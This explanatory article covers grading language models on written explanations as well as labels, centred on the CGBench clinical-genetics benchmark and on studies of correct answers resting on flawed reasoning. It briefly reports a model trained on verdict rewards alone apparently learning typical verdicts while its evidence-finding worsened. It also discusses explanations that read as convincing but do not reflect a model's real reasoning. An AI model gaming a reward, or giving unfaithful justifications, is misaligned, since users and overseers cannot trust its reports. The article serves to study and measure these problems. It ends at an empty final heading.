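# Grading language models in science on written explanations as well as classification labels

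## What is the difference between grading a label and grading an explanation?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which researchers compare language models. Most scientific benchmarks ask for a *structured label*, which is an answer chosen from a fixed set, such as a category, a code, or "met" or "not met". A program checks whether each label exactly matches an expert's choice, and the share that match is the model's label accuracy. Some benchmarks now also grade the *free-text explanation*, which is the reasoning a model or a person gives for an answer in ordinary language. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, consider these explanations useful for reasoning tasks because they can draw on facts from outside the question. A program can't grade them by exact matching, because two good explanations of the same answer may share almost no words.

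### One paper, three answers

Clinical genetics is a convenient example because its experts already record both a code and a reason. Curators, the specialists who decide whether a genetic variant causes disease, sort published evidence under codes from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). PS3 covers well-established functional studies, which are laboratory tests, showing that the variant gene or its protein works abnormally. PP4 covers a patient whose symptoms or family history point to a disease with a single genetic cause. The code names are due to change, but the logic behind them should stay the same according to teaching slides from the Mayo Foundation (2026).

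This example uses an invented paper about a variant that changes one amino acid in an enzyme. The researchers put the altered gene into a laboratory cell line and find, in three repeats, that the enzyme keeps 8% of its normal activity. They run the same test on forty other variants, twenty that cause disease and twenty that do not, and the test separates the two groups. They then look at splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and rejoins the RNA copy of a gene before it builds the protein. Some copies lose their last section, but the resulting shorter protein still works normally.

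An expert reads the paper, assigns PS3 and writes two sentences: "In a laboratory cell line, the variant enzyme kept 8% of normal activity across three repeats. The same test separated forty variants of known effect, so the result is good evidence of damage." The second sentence matters as much to a curator as the first. In *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion*, Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues (2019) calculated that, without a fuller statistical analysis, a test needs at least 11 variants of known effect before its result counts as even moderate evidence.

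Three models then answer the same question.

| Answer | Code | Reasons | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | PS3 | The enzyme kept 8% of its activity in a laboratory cell line, in a test that separated variants of known effect. | 1 |
| B | PS3 | Some RNA copies lose their last section, so the protein cannot work. | 1 |
| C | PP4 | The enzyme kept 8% of its activity in a test that separated variants of known effect. The cells came from the patient, so the result describes the patient's condition. | 0 |

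A human curator could also make the mistakes in B and C. Brnich and colleagues warn that abnormal splicing may not harm a protein's function, giving the example of a protein that loses its end and still works. They also generally advise curators to file tests on a patient's own material under PP4, so C would have been defensible if the cells had come from the patient.

Label accuracy here is two out of three. A and B get the same score, although anyone who relied on B's reasons would blame the damage on splicing, which the second experiment rules out. C gets a zero, the same as a model that picked the wrong code at random. A grader who read the reasons would probably pass A and C and fail B, which is also two out of three, but for a different pair of answers.

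The zero for C is still fair, because curators combine codes to reach a verdict on the variant, and evidence under the wrong code can shift that verdict. Some labels also depend on detailed rules about strength. Under *Updated ACMG/AMP specifications for variant interpretation and gene curations*, which covers a family of genetic disorders called RASopathies, PS3 applies at supporting strength for an abnormal result in one approved test and at moderate strength for abnormal results in two different ones. A model could read every experiment correctly but miscount the approved tests and get the label wrong.

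Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) found both kinds of mismatch in experiments with *e-SNLI*, the first large dataset of written explanations. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A small network trained on the second sentence alone, which is not enough to solve the task, still got 66% of labels right, because certain words are strong clues to the label ("sleeping", for instance, appears mostly in contradictions). When they trained the same kind of network to write explanations from the second sentence alone, only about 7% were correct. Another network, which was given both sentences, missed the words "facing the camera", chose the wrong label and gave an otherwise correct explanation for it, much as in answer C. Today's models write far better explanations than these 2018 networks, so the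 gap between 66% and 7% doesn't show how often today's models reach the right label for bad reasons.

### Four things "a good explanation" can mean

Whoever grades reasons has to decide what counts as good, and the word covers four properties that can come apart.

*Correspondence* is how far two explanations cite the same evidence and draw the same conclusion from it. One of the two is usually a *reference explanation*, an expert's written reasons used as the standard for grading a model's. Answer A corresponds to the expert's two sentences and answer B does not. Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) grade explanations this way in *CGBENCH*, a clinical genetics benchmark. They note that the method measures agreement with a human interpretation and does not allow for valid alternatives.

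*Soundness* is whether the stated evidence is real and supports the conclusion, regardless of whether anyone else would have argued the same way. Suppose the variant had really kept 80% of its activity, and the expert had taken the 8% from the wrong row of a table. A model that misread the same row would correspond perfectly to the expert's explanation but be unsound. Suppose instead that the researchers had also run a rescue experiment, in which the normal gene revived cells that lacked the enzyme and the variant gene did not. A model that cited only this experiment would be sound but fail on correspondence, because the expert cited something else.

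*Faithfulness* is separate from both properties. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually led the model to its answer. Suppose the model behind answer A had seen this variant during training, in a public database that listed it as harmful, and would have answered PS3 whatever the paper contained. Its explanation would be unfaithful, even though it is sound and matches the expert's. If the splicing result really did lead the model behind answer B to PS3, its explanation is faithful, but the reason it gives is bad. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts a definition from Camburu, which carries a warning that an accurate description of the model's decision process is different from a correct argument for the task.

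*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Answer B, written confidently and with the proper technical terms, may well convince someone who does not open the paper. If Answer A were cut to "8% activity, controls fine", it would be just as sound but might convince nobody.

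People's ratings also tend to measure plausibility when the raters have nothing to check an explanation against. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human raters cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who already understood how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. In their example, a court weighs a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a persuasive explanation for the model's real reasoning.

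A benchmark's grading method therefore limits what its scores can show. Comparing a model's explanation with a reference explanation can show how closely the two match. To judge whether the explanation is sound, a grader has to go back to the paper. Testing whether it reflects how the model reached its label requires experiments on the model itself.

### The vocabulary of grading

A few lines of code can grade a label, but grading an explanation takes a person or a *judge*, the field's term for a language model that grades another model's output. Either may score the response against a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria written for one task, each worth a number of points. For the invented paper, a rubric might give two points for citing the enzyme experiment and one point each for the drop in activity, the forty comparison variants and the laboratory origin of the cells. Answer A would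 earn five points, answer C four and answer B none.

A grader can pass a bad answer or explanation, or fail a good one. Its *false acceptance rate* is the share of bad ones it passes, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of good ones it fails. Suppose an expert sorts 100 explanations into 60 good and 40 bad, and a judge grades the same 100. If the judge passes 10 of the 40 bad ones and fails 6 of the 60 good ones, its false acceptance rate is 25% and its false rejection rate is 10%. Many papers instead report the complements, which here are a true negative rate of 75% and a true positive rate of 90%.

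Judge and expert agree on 84 of the 100 explanations, which sounds better than it is. The expert passes 60% and the judge 64%, and two graders who passed those shares at random would agree 52.8% of the time (0.60 × 0.64 + 0.40 × 0.36). *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two graders after removing what chance would produce. It divides the agreement above chance by the largest amount possible:

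κ = (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) ≈ 0.66

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

### From crowdworkers to experts

For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues had crowdworkers explain the labels of about 570,000 sentence pairs. A manual check of 1,000 explanations found an error rate of 9.62% overall and nearly 20% where the first sentence implied the second. An early attempt at automatic scoring used BLEU, a measure of word overlap, but it failed to separate good explanations from bad ones. Compared with the crowdworkers' explanations, one network's scored 22.4 and a further crowdworker's scored 22.5, yet only 35% of the network's explanations were correct even where its label was right. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that researchers who used the dataset resorted to comparing 50 to 100 explanations by hand. Language-model judges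 have since made larger comparisons practical. Two successors, CoS-E in 2019 and ECQA in 2021, added explanations to multiple-choice questions about everyday life. ECQA was meant to fix the poor quality of CoS-E, but when Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues rated 200 samples in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (2022), they found a valid line of reasoning in only 49% of ECQA's own explanations. The writers were mostly crowdworkers, and none of the free-text datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović catalogued in 2021 lists experts as its source.

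Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2022), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, found that crowdworkers often preferred explanations by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to those in the datasets. How often they did depended on the dataset and on how much help GPT-3 had. The researchers took 250 questions for each dataset, showed GPT-3 some worked examples and asked three crowdworkers to compare each pair of explanations. They tried examples from the dataset, then better ones they wrote themselves, and finally a filter, trained on crowdworkers' ratings, that picked the best of five attempts.

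| Dataset | Dataset's examples | Researchers' examples | Researchers' examples and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 / 20.3 | 78.9 / 7.2 | 93.5 / 2.9 |
| ECQA | 34.4 / 52.7 | 45.7 / 44.5 | 70.1 / 19.9 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 / 63.6 | 40.7 / 49.6 | 43.2 / 49.9 |

*Percentage of comparisons that favoured GPT-3's explanation / the dataset's explanation. The rest were ties.*

Without the researchers' help, crowdworkers preferred GPT-3's explanations only to those in CoS-E, many of which are ungrammatical. They preferred e-SNLI's explanations to GPT-3's with or without that help. In several of these comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed only weakly with one another. GPT-3 received the correct answer in advance, so the study tested how well it could justify an answer, not whether it could find one. In a further test, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that GPT-3 explained answers it had not chosen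 as well as those it had, so a reader's preference is poor evidence of faithfulness.

GPT-3 is several generations old, and newer models choose an answer and argue for it in one response. If crowdworkers preferred even GPT-3's text to some of the human-written explanations, those explanations are a weak standard for current models. Some benchmark builders have used explanations from specialists instead. Queen and colleagues took 2,680 explanations from the expert curators of ClinGen, a genetics resource funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and called for more evaluation of language models in science on free-text explanations as well as labels.

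## What happened when a genetics benchmark graded both?

CGBench takes its questions, labels and reference explanations from ClinGen's public records. Queen and colleagues tested eight language models on the labels, then had a judge compare explanations from three of the models with those of ClinGen's curators.

### Where the expert answers come from

ClinGen's curators assess whole genes as well as single variants, using published papers and existing databases. ClinGen does not sequence DNA itself. In April 2026 it had more than 2,700 contributors in 76 countries, according to Riggs (2026), in *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)*. It has trained more than 2,500 volunteers since 2018.

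Panels of specialists supervise the work. Variant panels adapt the general ACMG/AMP rules to particular genes and diseases, and 40 of them have full approval under a process that the US Food and Drug Administration recognises. Gene panels decide whether a gene causes a disease. *The ClinGen Syndromic Disorders Gene Curation Expert Panel* describes how one gene panel works. A curator classifies the evidence and presents it on a video call, and the members vote on the verdict. The curator then submits a written summary, which the chairs approve before ClinGen publishes it. CGBench uses the reasons that curators gave for a single code or experiment, which are more detailed than these summaries.

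Each code contains three decisions. In PS3, the P means the evidence points towards disease (a B would mean benign), the S means it is strong, and the 3 means it comes from functional studies. The number identifies a rule only within its group, so PS4 and PP4 refer to unrelated types of evidence. Queen and colleagues scored the three decisions separately. If the curators chose PS3, a model that answered PS4 would be right about the direction and strength but wrong about the type, while a model that answered PP4 would be right only about the direction.

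### The three tasks

| Task | What the model has to decide | Items | Items used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence scoring | Which code fits the paper | 239 | 205 |
| Evidence verification | Whether the paper meets a given code | 286 | 242 |
| Evidence extraction | Which experiments in the paper link a gene to a disease, and how strong each one is | 2,155 | 336 |

For every item, the model receives the paper's text, the disease, the variant or gene, how the disease is inherited, and the relevant ClinGen rules. It must give a label and explain its answer. The three totals add up to the benchmark's 2,680 curator explanations.

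The models had less to read than the curators. Queen and colleagues could automatically collect the full text of only about a fifth of the papers the curators cited, and they left out the rest. They also left out figures, tables and supplementary files, which often contain much of the evidence about a variant. Some wrong answers may therefore come from missing evidence rather than bad reasoning.

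### How the models did on labels

In evidence scoring, Queen and colleagues sampled each model five times per item. Precision is the share of a model's codes that the curators had also assigned. The table shows precision for random guessing and for the three models whose explanations the researchers later graded.

| Model | Pathogenic or benign | Strength | Type of evidence (exact code) |
|---|---|---|---|
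| Random guessing | 0.524 | 0.144 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o | 0.861 | 0.517 | 0.383 |
| Llama 4 | 0.837 | 0.471 | 0.361 |
| o4-mini | 0.743 | 0.494 | 0.420 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4o had the highest precision at the coarsest level and o4-mini had the highest at the finest, though most of o4-mini's exact codes were wrong. OpenAI trained o4-mini to reason at length before it answers, which may help with detailed rules.

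Some of the success at the coarsest level may come from memory. GPT-4o still did well at that level when the researchers replaced the paper with its catalogue number. Its precision there also fell from 0.903 to 0.333 on curations published after November 2024, the latest training cutoff of any tested model, although only about 15 items are that recent.

In evidence verification, most models labeled about two-thirds of the codes "met", while the curators had accepted 43%. GPT-4o had the best overall score, but it accepted 56% of the codes the curators had rejected and 80% of those they had accepted.

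The four models that attempted evidence extraction listed between 2.3 and 3.4 experiments per paper on average, compared with the curators' 1.3. About half of the evidence categories GPT-4o named matched the curators', and it found 79% of the categories the curators had named. The extra experiments aren't necessarily errors, since a curator may leave out a real experiment that seems unimportant. Models were worse at weighing the evidence than at finding it. ClinGen gives each type of experiment a default score, which curators can raise or lower. When o4-mini had found the right category, it matched the curators' choice to raise, lower or keep the score only 45% of the time, and the other models did worse.

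### How the judge compared explanations

Queen and colleagues published explanation scores for evidence scoring only, and only for answers with the right code. GPT-4o matched the curators' code on about 43% of the test items without worked examples and 53% with thirty, so its explanation scores cover only roughly 90 to 110 items. An answer with good reasons and the wrong code, like answer C in the invented example, was never sent to the judge.

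The judge compared a model's explanation with a curator's to decide whether the two referred to the same piece of evidence and drew similar conclusions from it. Its instructions were to ignore differences in wording, accept extra detail, and reject a pair if the explanations contradicted each other, relied on different experiments, or drew different conclusions from the same experiment. It reasoned step by step and then answered yes or no.

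The researchers tried three prompts with different amounts of context:

- The general prompt contained only the instructions and the two explanations.
- The task-aware prompt added a description of the task, the variant, the disease, the way it is inherited, and the code with its definition.
- The evidence-aware prompt added the paper itself.

The researchers chose the task-aware prompt because it agreed best with a small manual review, though the review also showed that the judge passed many poor matches. They had not expected that giving the judge the paper would make it less accurate. One possible reason they suggest is that a judge given the paper starts grading whether the explanations are correct rather than whether they match.

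Language models can favour whichever text comes first, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They sampled the judge 20 times and took the majority verdict. The table lists the share of each model's explanations that matched the curators', alongside the model's precision on exact codes.

| Model | Exact-code precision, no examples | Exact-code precision, 30 examples | Explanation agreement, no examples | Explanation agreement, 30 examples |
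|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.383 | 0.469 | 0.486 | 0.704 |
| Llama 4 | 0.361 | 0.469 | 0.534 | 0.564 |
| o4-mini | 0.420 | 0.472 | 0.657 | 0.683 |

With 30 examples, the three models were almost tied on labels, but Llama 4's explanations matched the curators' much less often than the other two models'. Someone choosing between GPT-4o and Llama 4 on label precision alone would have had no reason to prefer either. This is probably the best evidence in CGBench that explanations add information. However, each model's explanation score covers only the items it labeled correctly, so the models were not all scored on the same items.

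### Why did GPT-4o's explanations improve?

GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.486 to 0.704, far more than chance would explain. The other two models gained about 0.03 each, no more than the standard errors on their scores.

Each example gave a variant, a disease, its inheritance pattern, the curators' code and the curators' explanation, but no paper. A model given 30 examples had therefore read 30 samples of curators' writing. Queen and colleagues suggest that this let models copy the style of the explanations, which made the judge more likely to call them similar. If so, part of the rise did not come from understanding the papers better, and the judge did not fully follow its instruction to ignore wording.

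GPT-4o may also have learned something more useful, such as which kinds of experiment curators usually cite for each code. Its labels improved too, which style alone would not explain. Llama 4 saw the same kind of examples, but its explanation score hardly rose, so exposure to the curators' style is not enough to raise the score. One test would be to rewrite GPT-4o's original explanations in the curators' style, without changing their content, and grade them again. If agreement rose to about 0.70, style would explain most of the gain.

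### What does a mismatch mean?

Even in the best setting, about 30% of the explanations for correct labels did not match the curators'. Queen and colleagues write in their abstract that models "often hallucinate or misinterpret results even when correctly classifying evidence". That goes further than their test can show, because a hallucination is a claim that the source paper does not support, and the judge was not given that paper.

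The researchers concede that an explanation that doesn't match the curator's can still be a valid reading of the paper. In the invented example, an explanation that cited only the rescue experiment would be sound, but the judge would have to reject it because the curator cited the enzyme test. The judge would also reject an explanation that cited a made-up experiment. Both rejections count the same in the agreement score, so a human would have to compare the rejected explanations with the papers to find out how many were wrong.

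An explanation that matches can still be unsound, since a curator and a model can make the same mistake. The share of sound explanations could therefore be higher or lower than the agreement scores.

Queen and colleagues call for evaluation on "free-text explanations rather than solely on structured classification frameworks". Their results support this, since the explanation scores separated models that the labels could not. However, someone still has to check what a mismatch means.

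### Two models with similar explanations and different labels

Saadat and Fellay (2026) used ClinGen's records for a narrower test in *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*. They included only functional studies, which curators had labeled either PS3 (the variant damages function) or its benign counterpart, BS3 (it does not). They gave GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini 466 pairs, each made up of a variant and a paper.

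Each model first had to find the variant in the paper. The models failed to do this for 26% to 30% of the pairs, partly because researchers name the same variant in many ways. For the rest, each model stated the direction and strength of the evidence and wrote a summary of two to five sentences. It could also decline to decide, which o4-mini did in 8% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in fewer than 1%.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
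|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on direction | 93% | 96% |
| Specificity (share of BS3 cases labelled BS3) | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on strength, four grades | 0.36 | 0.34 |

These figures leave out the cases where a model could not find the variant or gave no decision. The models were also given the type of evidence to look for, which made the task easier than CGBench's evidence scoring and makes the low accuracy on strength more striking. Saadat and Fellay attribute the low accuracy to the way curators assign strength, which depends on how thoroughly researchers validated their test. Papers often report those details in figures or supplementary files.

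GPT-4.1 then scored how well each summary matched the curators' written reasons, from 1 (poor) to 5 (nearly complete). It scored each pair three times with the order swapped and did not see the paper. The two models received similar spreads of scores, although GPT-4o-mini had labelled most of the BS3 cases as damaging.

The rarity of BS3 cases may explain this apparent failure of the explanation score. A summary that reports damage where the curators found none should get a low mark, and GPT-4o-mini presumably wrote more of those. But the published rates imply that only 35 of the 337 cases it decided were BS3, and that it labelled 13 of those 35 correctly. They also imply that 29 of the 296 cases o4-mini decided were BS3, and that it labelled 24 of those correctly. Across both directions, GPT-4o-mini made 25 errors (7.4%) and o4-mini made 11 (3.7%).

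If a perfect judge had given a 1 to every summary with the wrong direction and a 5 to every other summary, the models' average scores would still have differed by only about 0.15 points. Similar scores therefore don't distinguish a good judge from a careless one.

Accuracy on direction has the same weakness. A model that always answered PS3 would have scored about 90%, so 93% and 96% are less impressive than they seem. Specificity showed the difference because it counts only the BS3 cases, but with only 35 and 29 such cases, both values are rough. Breaking down the explanation scores the same way would show whether the judge detects summaries that get the direction wrong.

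Both models chose the wrong strength grade about two-thirds of the time. The judge's instructions emphasised the main experimental results and factual consistency, so a summary that reported an experiment accurately could score well even if its strength grade was wrong. That may be reasonable for a tool that helps a curator find evidence, but a curator who relied on the strength grade would also need the label score.

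### Newer models and other ways to grade the reasons

The models in CGBench date from 2024 and early 2025. Later studies have tested newer models but also changed the task and the grading method, so their results do not show how a current model would do on the same comparison.

*VariantBench* (Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues, 2025) gave models numerical evidence about 100 variants and checked their justification for each of five ACMG/AMP criteria against those numbers, so it didn't need a curator's explanation. This is closer to a test of soundness than of correspondence, but it is harder to apply to laboratory experiments, where the evidence is spread through a paper. The models were no newer than CGBench's. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Claude 3 Opus, both on the final labels and on detecting which criteria applied.

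Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, graded models' reasons as lists of evidence types. The models read papers about a gene and a disease, listed the types of experimental evidence in each paper, and gave one of five verdicts on whether the gene causes the disease. The researchers compared the lists and verdicts with those of ClinGen's curators for 220 gene–disease pairs. They scored the lists with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of the curators' items that the model found.

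GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, each working alone, both got 20.9% of verdicts right, but their evidence scores were 0.207 and 0.451, respectively. As with GPT-4o and Llama 4, two models with the same label score differed a great deal in the evidence behind it.

Lee and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 78.2%, but its evidence score fell from 0.367 to 0.286. The model may have learned which verdicts ClinGen's panels usually reach. When they also rewarded it for finding the right evidence, its accuracy was almost the same, at 78.6%, but its evidence score rose to 0.557. A list of evidence types is easier to grade than prose, but it does not show whether the model understood the experiments.

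The most recent of these studies, *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), used human graders again. It introduced ClinGeX, a system that uses DeepSeek-V4 to search databases and follow written procedures for genetic analysis, and compared it with other systems on 223 recent cases. ClinGeX matched the expert classification for 89.9% of 79 variants from ClinVar, a public archive of variant reports, but for only 53.0% of 66 gene–disease pairs from ClinGen. The first figure isn't comparable with CGBench's 0.420, because ClinGeX classified whole variants using many sources, while CGBench's models chose a code for one paper.

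Nine experts also rated the written reports, without knowing which system had produced them, on whether the main results were correct and the reasoning was sound. They gave ClinGeX's reports the top rating for overall acceptability in 88.6% of the variant cases and 66.7% of the gene–disease cases. ClinGeX's gene–disease reports received the top rating more often than its classifications matched ClinGen's, so the experts seem to have fully accepted some reports that disagreed with ClinGen. Biomni, a biomedical research agent, showed the same pattern, with 35.5% of its classifications matching and 43.9% of its reports receiving the top rating. The experts may have thought that another verdict was defensible, or a well-written report may have led them to miss an error. Only one expert rated each case, so the ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

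## How often is the label right and the reasoning wrong?

The main empirical argument for grading explanations has three premises: that models can reach correct labels by guessing, recalling an answer or taking a shortcut; that success of this kind does not carry over to new cases; and that anyone who reads the model's reasons can tell such success from real understanding. If all three hold, label accuracy overstates how well a model will do outside the benchmark, and grading the reasons shows by how much.

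Researchers have mostly tested this argument by counting how many correct answers come with flawed reasoning. Their figures range from under 1% to over 90% of correct answers, partly because they tested different models and partly because they disagreed about what counts as a flaw.

### How many correct answers are luck?

Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random among *n* options. It gets k + (1 − k)/n of the items right, so the lucky share of its correct answers is

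luck = [(1 − k)/n] / [k + (1 − k)/n]

If a model knows the answers to 70% of four-option items and guesses at random on the other 30%, it gets a quarter of those guesses right, which is 7.5% of all items. Its accuracy is 77.5%, and 9.7% of its correct answers are lucky guesses (7.5/77.5). If the items have two options and the model knows only 30% of them, its accuracy is still 65%, but 54% of its correct answers are lucky guesses (35/65).

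| Items known | 2 options | 4 options | 20 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 37% | 10% |
| 70% | 18% | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 0.6% |

*Share of correct answers that are luck.*

Luck matters most for weak models on yes-or-no questions. A model can often guess the right answer in CGBench's "met or not met" task, but rarely when it must choose among the benchmark's many exact codes.

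The formula doesn't account for partial knowledge, which can let a model rule out two of four options and guess between the other two. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on Spain's residency exam, a four-option test that doctors take to enter specialist training. Even the lowest-confidence tenth of each model's answers were right 30% to 45% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. By the formula, luck would explain about three-quarters of the correct answers in that tenth for the weakest model and about 40% for the best. It would explain a much smaller share of the correct answers given with higher confidence.

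### Recall and shortcuts

A model can produce a correct label from recall, without reading anything. In CGBench, GPT-4o could often tell harmful genetic variants from benign ones given only a paper's catalogue number. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* describes a related gap between recalling facts and reasoning about cases on a prenatal diagnosis exam. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every matching question correctly, and models equalled or beat physicians at recalling facts. But on case descriptions, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician.

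Models can take a shortcut on the residency exam too, by answering image questions from the text alone. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues gave two models 171 questions that came with a clinical image, then repeated them without the image and with an image from a different question. Gemma-3-27B got 67.8% right with the correct image, 69.6% with no image and 67.3% with the wrong one. Its medically trained version, MedGemma-27B, showed the same pattern. Both models answered more than half of the questions correctly all three times, so the text was enough for those questions. The answers are still correct, but they are no evidence that a model can read a scan.

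Models can therefore reach correct labels in all three ways. Establishing how often they do so is harder, and most researchers have tried by checking the reasons behind correct answers.

### Which models give bad reasons for right answers?

The best-known study is still an early medical one, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason to one of five choices, and a physician from the right specialty marked each part. It chose correctly 81.6% of the time, about as often as physicians who took the quizzes without reference works, but 35.5% of its correct answers had a flaw in at least one part. The image description was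 flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

Guessing among five options would account for only about 6% of those correct answers, so most of the flaws did not indicate a lucky guess. In one case GPT-4V misdescribed the picture by failing to recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause, but it correctly diagnosed syphilis from several other pieces of evidence.

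The rate was lower in a mathematics study. Boye and Moëll (2025), in *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*, gave eight models 50 word problems, nearly all of them new. Boye, an experienced teacher, marked the answers and the solutions separately. Of 400 responses, 211 had the right answer, and 21 of those (10%) had a wrong solution. Six other responses had sound reasoning but a slip that led to the wrong answer, like answer C in the invented example.

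In the problem that produced the most right answers with wrong solutions, models had to decide whether the 12 edges of a cube can be numbered from 1 to 12 so that the four edges of every face add up to the same total. Every edge belongs to two faces, so the six totals must add up to 156 and each must be 26. Several models stopped there and answered "yes". That answer is right, but the fact that 156 is divisible by six does not show that a suitable numbering exists, and a full solution has to give one.

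Stronger models' right answers are usually less likely to rest on wrong reasoning. In Boye and Moëll's test, all four of Mixtral's right answers had wrong solutions, compared with three of GPT-4o's 17 and two of o3-mini's 42. On the Spanish exam, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues asked the models to justify accepting or rejecting each option, and a judge compared the reasons with physicians' published commentary on 108 questions. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, rejected at least one wrong option for a bad reason in 38% of its correct answers. The rate was 19% for Qwen3-14B, 15% for MedGemma-27B and 13% for Gemma-3-27B, although these three are too close to rank. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gives error rates for 17 models' clinical reasoning across both right and wrong answers, ranging from 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus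 4.5 and GLM 5 to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B.

The number of options has a less consistent effect. Boye and Moëll attribute some of their mismatches to questions of the form "Is it possible to…?", which a model can get right by just answering "no". But in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) found flawed reasoning behind correct answers slightly more often on arithmetic problems (55%) than on multiple-choice science questions (51%), even though a blind guess almost never works in arithmetic. Luck can't explain that result, but the way Advani scored the reasoning may.

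### What counts as a flaw?

Advani collected 10,734 step-by-step answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Advani reported that 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model, had "fundamentally flawed reasoning". Three judge models scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). Advani averaged each answer's scores and called the answer flawed if the average was below 0.8.

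Under that rule, a four-step answer with one wrong step and a two-step answer with one partly flawed step both score 0.75 and count as flawed. A five-step answer with one wrong step scores 0.8 and passes. Some of the answers counted as flawed are as bad as Advani's example, in which a model works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and still writes 12. Others may contain only one vague sentence. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flaws and raising false alarms. The judges agreed fairly well on 500 steps (kappa 0.66), but they could all be too strict.

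Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest rate of the three, although Advani considers it relatively strong. Advani suggests that its longer answers gave it more chances to make an error, but an average over steps should not penalise length in itself.

A much narrower test gives much lower rates. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from about 65,000 responses to multiple-choice questions, mostly on history and politics, and asked a judge which option the remaining text supported. When the original answer was right, the judge picked something else in only 0.6% to 2.0% of the English responses, depending on the model. In Korean the range was 6.3% to 8.9%, though some of that may come from the machine translation the judge read. This test catches reasoning that leads to a different answer or to none, but it misses false arguments for the right option.

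Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, show that the rate for recent models depends heavily on what counts as wrong reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and Yeadon settled their disagreements. Of 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In eight of those, the model had repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that could not change the answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two of the 154 (1.3%).

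In one of those two, the question was how many values in a set fall below 14. The model wrongly argued that the values come in identical pairs. The pair that mattered was actually 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

| Study | Models | What counts as a flaw | Correct answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovalle and colleagues | Six open models, in English | The reasoning does not point to the answer | 0.6–2.0% |
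| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | The argument for the answer fails | 1.3% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | The same | Any false step | 16% |
| Boye and Moëll | Eight models, from Mixtral to o3-mini | The solution is wrong | 10% |
| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues | Four open models, 8 to 27 billion parameters | A bad reason for rejecting any wrong option | 13–38% |
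| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4V | An error in any of three parts | 35.5% |
| Advani | Three open models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | An average step score below 0.8 | 50–69% |

The studies also differ in their models and questions, so the table can't isolate the effect of using a stricter definition. Only the two rows from Yeadon and colleagues use the same solutions, and in those rows the stricter definition gives a rate 12 times as high.

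If a single fault is enough to fail an answer, small error rates add up quickly. If a model had a 5% chance of giving a bad reason for each of three wrong options, about 14% of its correct answers would count as flawed. Requiring the expert's own reason would be even stricter. On the Spanish exam, the judge accepted most of the models' reasons for rejecting options, but only 14% to 18% of all their reasons matched the physician's. It rated another 64% to 74% as different but valid, which CGBench's judge would have had to reject.

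### Final answers and full proofs

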